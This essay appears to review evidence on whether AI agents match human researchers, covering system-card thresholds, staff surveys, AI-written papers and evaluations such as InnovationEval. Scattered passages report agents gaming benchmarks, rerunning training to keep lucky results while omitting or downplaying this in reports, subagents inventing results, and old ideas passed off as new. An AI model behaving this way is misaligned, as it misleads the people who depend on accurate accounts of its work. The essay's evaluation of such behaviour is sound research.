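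The agent's best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. But the agent was working directly to raise its score on this audit, and its 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts. Anthropic's staff had to produce a model that behaves well in many situations the audit doesn't cover. The early version had also received some alignment training, so the agent's 65% is partly due to the staff's work.

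The claim that Sonnet 5 nearly matched Anthropic's full alignment training is true for this one audit score, but it is not known whether its version would behave as well as the released model in ordinary use.

### AI research thresholds in hours of expert work

Anthropic has also compared its models with researchers without timing the researchers' work. When it releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. For several years, Anthropic could cite a model's failure on a set of research tasks in the system card as evidence that the model could not dangerously speed up AI research. Each task had a threshold, which Anthropic translated into hours of human work.

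According to Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, these numbers came from Anthropic's estimates of how long a person would need to reach a given score. Most tasks also had a reference solution written by an expert. On a task to speed up low-level code, for example, Anthropic equated a program four times faster than the original with one hour of work, 200 times faster with eight hours and 300 times faster with 40 hours. The card doesn't describe any group of people who worked on the task for 40 hours and made the program 300 times faster.

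The table shows the main tasks and how three models from 2026 did. Lower is better for forecasting.

| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 (February) | Mythos Preview (April) | Opus 5 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster low-level code | 200× = 8 hours, 300× = 40 hours | 190× | 399× | 449× |
| Forecasting error | Under 5.3 = 40 hours | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.68 |
| Faster training of a small language model | Over 4× = 4–8 hours | 34× | 52× | 69× |
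| Training a simulated four-legged robot | Over 12 = 4 hours | 21.0 | 30.9 | 31.3 |
| Compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% = 40 hours | 65.8% | 77.2% | 80.9% |

By these estimates, Mythos Preview passed two of the three 40-hour thresholds. Opus 5 passed only one, because its forecasts were worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the model "exceeds top human performance thresholds on all but two of these tasks", the exceptions being forecasting and the compiler.

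The label "top human performance" overstates what some of these thresholds represent. For the task of training a language model, the threshold is a single expert solution that is four times faster than the original code. Opus 5 beat it by a wide margin, but nobody knows what the best human engineers would have achieved with a week to work on the task.

The hour estimates are also very sensitive to changes in the score. On the low-level code task, a 300-fold speedup is only 50% better than a 200-fold one but represents five times as many hours of human work. Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one, so changing the software around the model raised the estimate from less than eight hours to more than 40.

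The cards report the best result on several tasks. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 30 trials of every test and in most cases reported the maximum. If the trials differed only by noise, the maximum would exceed the average by about two standard deviations, as calculated earlier. A person who spends 40 hours on a problem usually gets one attempt.

Mythos Preview found two new ways to raise its score without doing the intended work. Anthropic excluded the affected runs and had people check the top-scoring runs for gaming.

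### What a 40-hour pass does and doesn't mean

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, takes the model's two passes at the 40-hour thresholds as a sign that its 50% time horizon is more than 40 hours. That would mean the model would succeed half the time at tasks of that length on METR's tests.

This evidence neither confirms nor refutes the claim of a 40-hour horizon. METR uses many tasks, and most of its times come from people who did them. Anthropic's figure comes from three tasks with estimated times, and a model can pass the threshold for low-level code with one good run.

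A threshold can still serve Anthropic's purpose, because a model that fails every task an expert could do in a day is unlikely to replace the expert. But passing the tasks doesn't show that a model can replace the expert, so the tests became uninformative once models passed nearly all of them.

The claim that Opus 5 exceeds the thresholds on all but two tasks holds if "top human performance" means the standards Anthropic set. Nobody has timed experts doing the tasks, so it is not known whether those thresholds represent four, eight or 40 hours of expert work.

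The Mythos Preview card also compares the model with people who did the same task. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had given 57 candidates from the US job market for machine learning in biology two to three hours to predict the properties of RNA sequences and design new ones. Mythos Preview made eight attempts of up to two hours each. Its average score was above the candidates' 90th percentile on prediction and above their 75th on design, but below the best candidate's score on both.

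Anthropic concludes that the model can "match the top performers" in this job market. That is true if "top performers" means the top quarter and the task takes a few hours. The candidates took the test at various times since 2018, so many would have lacked today's AI assistants. Even so, this result is much easier to interpret than an estimate of hours, because it shows where the model ranks among real people.

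### What the 2026 cards use instead

By February 2026, Anthropic was relying mainly on the opinions of its own staff. It asked 16 of them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do so. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave higher answers and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported a final result of none out of 16.

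METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises this survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish an estimate of 45% from one of zero. Its wording also hinted at the expected answer, and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but partly because of evidence from elsewhere, and it considered Anthropic's own evidence inadequate.

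Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview and didn't follow up. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its scaffold. The main complaints included poor judgement, unreliable checking of its own work and trouble managing vague, week-long tasks.

The card for Opus 5 relies on three other kinds of evidence:

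- Staff used the model extensively in their daily work and did not find it close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones.
- An index that combines many benchmarks put the model above the long-term trend but level with Mythos 5, so Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration.
- Internal measures showed that AI was speeding up the company's work, mostly in engineering, but had not doubled the pace of its progress.

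Daily use is in some ways a better test than any of the timed tasks, because it includes long projects, vague instructions and mistakes that nobody notices until later. But the comparison has no fixed tasks or scores, and Anthropic publishes only some of its internal measures, so outsiders can't repeat it. The people who judge the model also work for the company that wants to release it.

Productivity estimates have similar problems. Staff estimates of the gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. The Mythos Preview card puts productivity with AI at about four times the level without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what that figure means. Read literally, it means the company would be as happy with technical employees who had no AI but each did four hours of work in an hour. Anthropic doesn't think that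 a gain in personal productivity speeds up AI progress by the same factor, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

The claim that Opus 5 can't replace Anthropic's whole research staff holds, since the people who work with it every day say it isn't close to doing the whole job. How far it falls short is unclear. Anthropic describes a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers", but that description includes no number of hours or tasks that an outsider could check. It is also unclear whether recent models could replace an entry-level researcher, since five of the 18 people surveyed in April thought Mythos Preview already could or had an even chance of doing so within months.

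## Whole research projects compared with the papers humans wrote

In most comparisons so far, people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success, and the agent had to raise a score. Researchers also have to decide which approach deserves months of work, what evidence would settle a question, and when to abandon an idea. A few tests leave those decisions to the agent and compare its work with papers that people wrote.

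### The AI Scientist: one paper in three

Some developers point to peer review as proof that their systems can do research. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that runs a whole project. It proposes ideas and drops those that closely resemble published work. It then runs experiments in several branches, continues from the most promising one, and writes up the results as a paper.

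With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of these papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on deep-learning ideas that hadn't worked. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two scored below it.

The successful paper never received a final decision because the team had decided beforehand to withdraw it. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* notes that the organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, a final check that could still have led to rejection. The organisers told the team that the paper would very probably have been accepted.

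The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance, the team could expect about two acceptances, and would get one or none about 22% of the time. With one acceptance, The AI Scientist did slightly worse than the workshop's average submission, by a margin that chance could easily explain. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into such a workshop.

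People also helped to choose the three papers. They filtered the system's output at each stage for ideas that suited the workshop, code that worked and correct formatting, but they didn't edit the papers. Human authors drop weak projects too, so the filtering isn't unfair in itself, but it means that people did some of the researcher's work of deciding what is worth submitting.

The system's main advantage was that it was fast and cheap. Scientific American reports that a paper took about 15 hours and cost about $140, while Schneider estimates that a student might need a full semester to produce a first accepted workshop paper. Even if only one AI paper in three is accepted, that is a very large saving if there is a use for workshop papers of this quality.

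Lu and colleagues also built an Automated Reviewer to grade more of the system's papers, and describe it as about as accurate as human reviewers. This is true of balanced accuracy, which averages how often a reviewer accepts papers that the conference accepted and how often it rejects papers that the conference rejected. The Automated Reviewer scored 66% on the most recent papers tested, the same as human reviewers had scored on other papers in a 2021 NeurIPS experiment. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human reviewers accepted only 17% of such papers. Its score matched theirs because it rejected fewer of the papers that the conference had accepted, but its leniency makes it a poor judge of whether a weak paper deserves publication.

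The claim that a fully AI-generated paper passed peer review is true only of the first round at one workshop. People had selected three AI-generated papers, and one of them passed. This doesn't show that the system matched researchers who publish at leading conferences. Lu and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves and concluded that none was good enough for the main ICLR conference.

### Zochi's paper at ACL

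The main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, are much harder to get into. In May 2025, Intology's *zochi publishes a paper* announced that the company's system Zochi had "independently" passed peer review there. The previous year's acceptance rate was 21.3%, and Intology says the final score of Zochi's paper put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

Intology's staff gave Zochi a broad research area, methods for bypassing language models' safeguards. According to the company, Zochi chose the specific direction, designed the method, ran the experiments and wrote most of the text. Staff made the figures, fixed formatting and small errors, and checked all the results and code. They also wrote the replies to the reviewers. Those replies can affect whether a paper is accepted, so it is wrong to say this one passed peer review "independently".

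Intology submitted only one paper, which it says it chose because the work was valuable enough to publish. It doesn't say how many projects Zochi had completed. If the company picked the best of 50, for example, the acceptance reflects Zochi's best work rather than its typical work. An earlier version of the paper had appeared at an ICLR workshop, so reviewers' comments may have improved the project before it reached ACL.

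A single acceptance is also weak evidence because peer review is noisy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* cites two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A system whose papers get into ACL only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first try, and companies whose first try fails have little reason to announce it.

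Intology's claim about Zochi holds if narrowed to one paper accepted at ACL, with humans checking the work, making the figures and replying to reviewers. This is still a stronger result than The AI Scientist's, since ACL rejects roughly four in five human submissions. Intology's larger claim, that Zochi is "the first PhD-level agent", is undecided, because a doctoral student has to produce several good papers over some years, and one selected paper can't show how often Zochi would succeed.

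### The shadow evaluations

In August 2026, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published two "shadow evaluations", meant to avoid both the noise of peer review and the problem of picking out successes. In each, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer. The agent can't find the paper's answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the question.

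Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One is about whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other is about designing an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. The alarm has to work without access to the right answers, and it has to use properties of tabular models that other kinds of model lack.

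Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, separate credits for GPUs, full web access and, after a one-day extension, six days. Its task was to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The authors then filled in a review form like the one NeurIPS uses:

| Criterion | Personality traits | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
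| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and fetched reviews by email. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the scaffold, which people had to fix. This surprised Kirgis and colleagues. In their survey before the test, nine of 11 respondents had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

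The agents also reported their results fairly honestly. They tended to start with exciting claims and drop them when the evidence was weak. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant score gaming.

### How the agents failed

Both authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. The trouble started when those ideas ran into difficulties. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures:

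- Poor judgement about what a good paper needs. The agents tested ideas on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and treated weak negative results as findings.
- Uncreative responses to criticism. When AI reviewers attacked the design of a study, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning it.
- Failure to start again. The agent on the tabular-data question rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days defending the conclusion that nothing of the kind could work.
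- Poor use of resources. The agent on the personality question planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. It spent just over a third of its $3,000, and the other agent spent about 40%.
- Forgotten instructions. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The agents already had plenty of reviews, though better ones might have helped. Their own review subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems the human graders later complained about. But it mixed serious flaws with trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They also put too much trust in the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. Its approval is therefore doubtful evidence of quality, including for ScientistTwo's papers, which it rated about level with human ones.

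Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use those judgements to train agents to do better research. But both papers under review were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, they repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made one clear improvement by finding and using real data that had changed over time, but it still ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It also had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out ideas, leaving a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

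### Do the two rejections hold up?

These are negative results, so the flaws that matter are the ones that made the agents look worse than they are.

The human baseline was very strong, since small teams of specialists had worked on each question for months, while the agents had six days. More time might not have helped the agents much, because the OpenClaw agents left most of their money unspent and the graders objected mainly to which experiments were chosen, not how many. The agents also had to answer only one question from each paper.

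Selection also helped the humans. People write up the projects that worked, so a test built on finished papers leaves out questions on which good researchers spent months and found nothing. This mattered in the tabular-data project. Viet Nguyen, the lead author who graded it, wrote that in his experience the signals the agent tried indeed don't work. His experience matched the agent's results, but the agent wrongly concluded from a few failures that no signal of this kind could work. The agent had to submit something, while a human team at the same point could look for another approach and might not submit a paper if it never found one.

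The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Either could have lowered the scores. One of the tabular-data paper's authors was also on the core team that ran the evaluation, and some of that team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Kirgis and colleagues disclose these problems and published the full reviews. The bias would have to be very large to matter, because a borderline acceptance needs 4 out of 6. The specific complaints are also hard to attribute to bias, such as the lack of results charts in the personality paper's main text. However, nobody has reported independent scores for the two human papers on the same form, so the size of the gap between the human and AI papers is unknown.

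A bug in the OpenClaw scaffold forced the agent to restart 14 times on the tabular-data question and five times on the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. The repeat in Codex makes it unlikely that the bug caused the main failures.

The largest weakness is the sample of only two research questions. An agent that produced an acceptable paper 30% of the time, the median forecast in the survey, would fail twice in a row 49% of the time (0.7²). Both papers scored far below the standard for an acceptable paper, which is more informative than a count of failures, but this sample can't show how agents would do on easier or more incremental projects.

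The claim that the agents could do the engineering but not the research holds for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on these two questions. The broader claim that "today's frontier models cannot solve weeks-long, open-ended AI research questions" is undecided, because the test covered only two questions and didn't include the strongest models of the time.

### InnovationEval: finding a training method again

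In October 2026 Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which also lets the agent choose its approach but keeps a numerical score. Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one, then compared the agents' improvement with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a successful method from a January 2026 paper. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

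GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the paper. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to.

Sol's method also made training much slower. If the existing method scores 50 and SDPO scores 60, a new method that scores 53.5 has achieved 35% of the gain. But if each of its training steps takes longer, it may have reached only 51.5, or 15% of the gain, by the time SDPO finishes. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times, Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain. That figure also counts only the part of the method that the task allowed, so slower training may not explain the whole drop.

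The lower figure is fairer for most purposes, because training time costs money and a user with more training time could also have run the existing method for longer.

Both agents also knowingly inflated their scores by rerunning training and keeping the lucky results. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns briefly and only for some measures, while Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports presented old ideas as new. Anyone who read only the reports would have thought both agents had succeeded.

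This is quite different from the shadow evaluations, where the agents withdrew their own best claims. One possible reason is that the agents in InnovationEval had a score to improve. Different models and instructions could also explain the difference.

### What happened when the models knew the answer

Some newer models had probably learned about SDPO in training, so Owen and Bye used them to see whether knowing the idea was enough.

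GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, without citing a source for the method. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly. In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original result.

Agents that knew the idea still had trouble making it work, so a lack of ideas alone can't explain Sol's 15%. PaperBench also found in 2025 that agents could write code for a published method but rarely matched its results.

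Human engineers might also have fallen short of the published gain. In the effort described earlier, Raff could not replicate 36% of papers without the authors' code. To separate the agents' weaknesses from the difficulty of reproducing SDPO, Epoch AI would need to give the paper to a few ML engineers with the same 3,000 GPU-hours. Their average gain would be a better baseline than the published one.

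### Do the InnovationEval results hold up?

InnovationEval's human baseline is one paper, which Epoch AI chose because its method worked. Many researchers were probably looking for better post-training methods at the same time, and most won't have found anything as good. If 100 teams had each spent 3,000 GPU-hours on the problem, the typical team might have achieved 0% of SDPO's gain, and Sol's 15% would be better than that. The agents fell short of a successful project, which is a much higher standard than a typical researcher with the same resources.

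Owen and Bye compare results rather than effort, so it isn't clear whether the agents or the humans had more resources. The agents had 3,000 GPU-hours, a large budget compared with the ten hours in PostTrainBench. SDPO came from researchers who could talk to colleagues and read new papers while they worked, whereas the agents had no internet access.

The choice of model may also have hurt the agents' results. Kirgis and colleagues say Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied to the version Epoch AI tested, they partly explain its failure. The limits can't have been severe on every task, because Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record in Prime Intellect's optimiser experiment.

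A larger set of papers would help. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses a similar design with five papers that leading conferences had singled out. The agent gets the data, the tests and the older methods, but not the method the paper introduced. However, all five papers are public, so new models may have read them, as GPT-6 Astra had apparently read about SDPO. Rediscovery tests therefore need a new paper for almost every generation of models.

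The claim that agents found nothing comparable to SDPO holds for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Owen and Bye also conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but InnovationEval is only weak evidence for this because it covers one method in one area. Anthropic's reports on how its staff use Opus 5 are better evidence because they cover the whole job.

### Improving a score and choosing a direction

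These failures may seem hard to square with the agents' success on speedruns, Kaggle problems and the weak-to-strong task. The table shows how much each kind of test left to the agent:

| Test | Who chose the question | Who chose the approach | What decided success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle competitions | People | Agent | A score on held-back data |
| nanoGPT speedrun | People | Agent, usually from known methods | Training steps or time |
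| InnovationEval | People | Agent, which had to find something new | A score, then a check by people |
| Shadow evaluations | People | Agent | Expert judgement |
| The AI Scientist | Agent, within a theme | Agent | Peer review |
| Zochi | Agent, within an area | Agent | Peer review, with human help |

Agents do well when they can get a reliable score quickly and combine existing methods. They do worse when the method has to be new, even if they still get a score. InnovationEval is one example, and another is Prime Intellect's May 2026 speedrun, where neither agent made progress in the run that required every idea to be novel.

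*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) counted how often agents come up with something new when they are asked only for a better score. It took each model's best of three attempts at each AI research task, which gave 252 solutions. Most of them combined established techniques. Only three (1.2%) contained a core idea that clearly went beyond known approaches, while 16 (6.3%) exploited a weakness in the test. GPT-5.5 produced eight of those 16. The three novel solutions came from looking at a particular task in a new way, and the best-scoring models weren't especially likely to produce them.

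That 1.2% has no human baseline, because nobody applied the same strict definition of novelty to 252 solutions by people. Most of those would probably also have combined known techniques. About a third of recent speedrun records introduced a new idea, but METR used a different definition, and records include only successful attempts. The evidence therefore supports the claim that novelty is rare in agents' solutions, but doesn't settle whether it is rarer than in researchers' work.

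*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) does compare agents with people, using ML competitions. It found that agents often try things far from any human solution but struggle to turn them into better results. It also measured how much each attempt differed from the same agent's or person's earlier ones. Over time, scores rose and this novelty fell for both people and agents. Settling on one approach and refining it is therefore normal, but the agents in the shadow evaluations settled within hours on approaches that weren't working.

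The best evidence that agents can choose a direction comes from outside ML. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, but no scientific ideas, and told them to make useful progress. Within weeks the agents had produced paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers have found no major error in what they have checked so far, but expect a full review to take months. They also describe a result that Anthropic reported in August 2026, in which an employee with no mathematical training left every mathematical decision to an unreleased Claude model. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas and proved that over 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis satisfy it, up from a previous best of about 42%.

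A computer can check each step of a mathematical proof, so an agent finds out for certain whether an idea has worked. ML experiments are less conclusive. If a method fails on a small dataset, the idea may be wrong, the dataset may be too small, or the code may have a bug. The agents in the shadow evaluations repeatedly assumed the idea was wrong. Agents that choose well among proof strategies may therefore still choose badly among ML experiments.

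### How much a missing skill would slow things down

The essay that accompanied the shadow evaluations, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, considers two possibilities. If the bottlenecks to fully automated research are easy to remove, AI progress could speed up dramatically. If many bottlenecks remain and are hard to overcome, even a hundredfold speedup in the parts that AI can do would bring only a small gain overall. The second case rests on Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If agents make a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

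overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If agents do half of the work 100 times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or just under two. The speedup depends heavily on that share, and would be about nine if agents could speed up 90% of the work that much.

Nobody has measured how much AI research requires the judgement the agents lacked. Kirgis and colleagues concede that much of the progress at AI companies may come from raising well-defined scores, so open-ended research might matter less than their test implies. Cheap experiments could also make up for some poor judgement, because a company that can afford to try 100 mediocre ideas doesn't need to know in advance which will work.

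### Newer models

GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are no longer the best models. Kirgis and colleagues planned to run more papers with Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand InnovationEval. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have.

In a newer study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. This makes it less likely that the newest models have overcome every weakness found in the summer. But a research institute's daily work is too different from inventing a training method to show how they would do on either test. It is still unknown whether the newest models can match researchers on a whole ML project.
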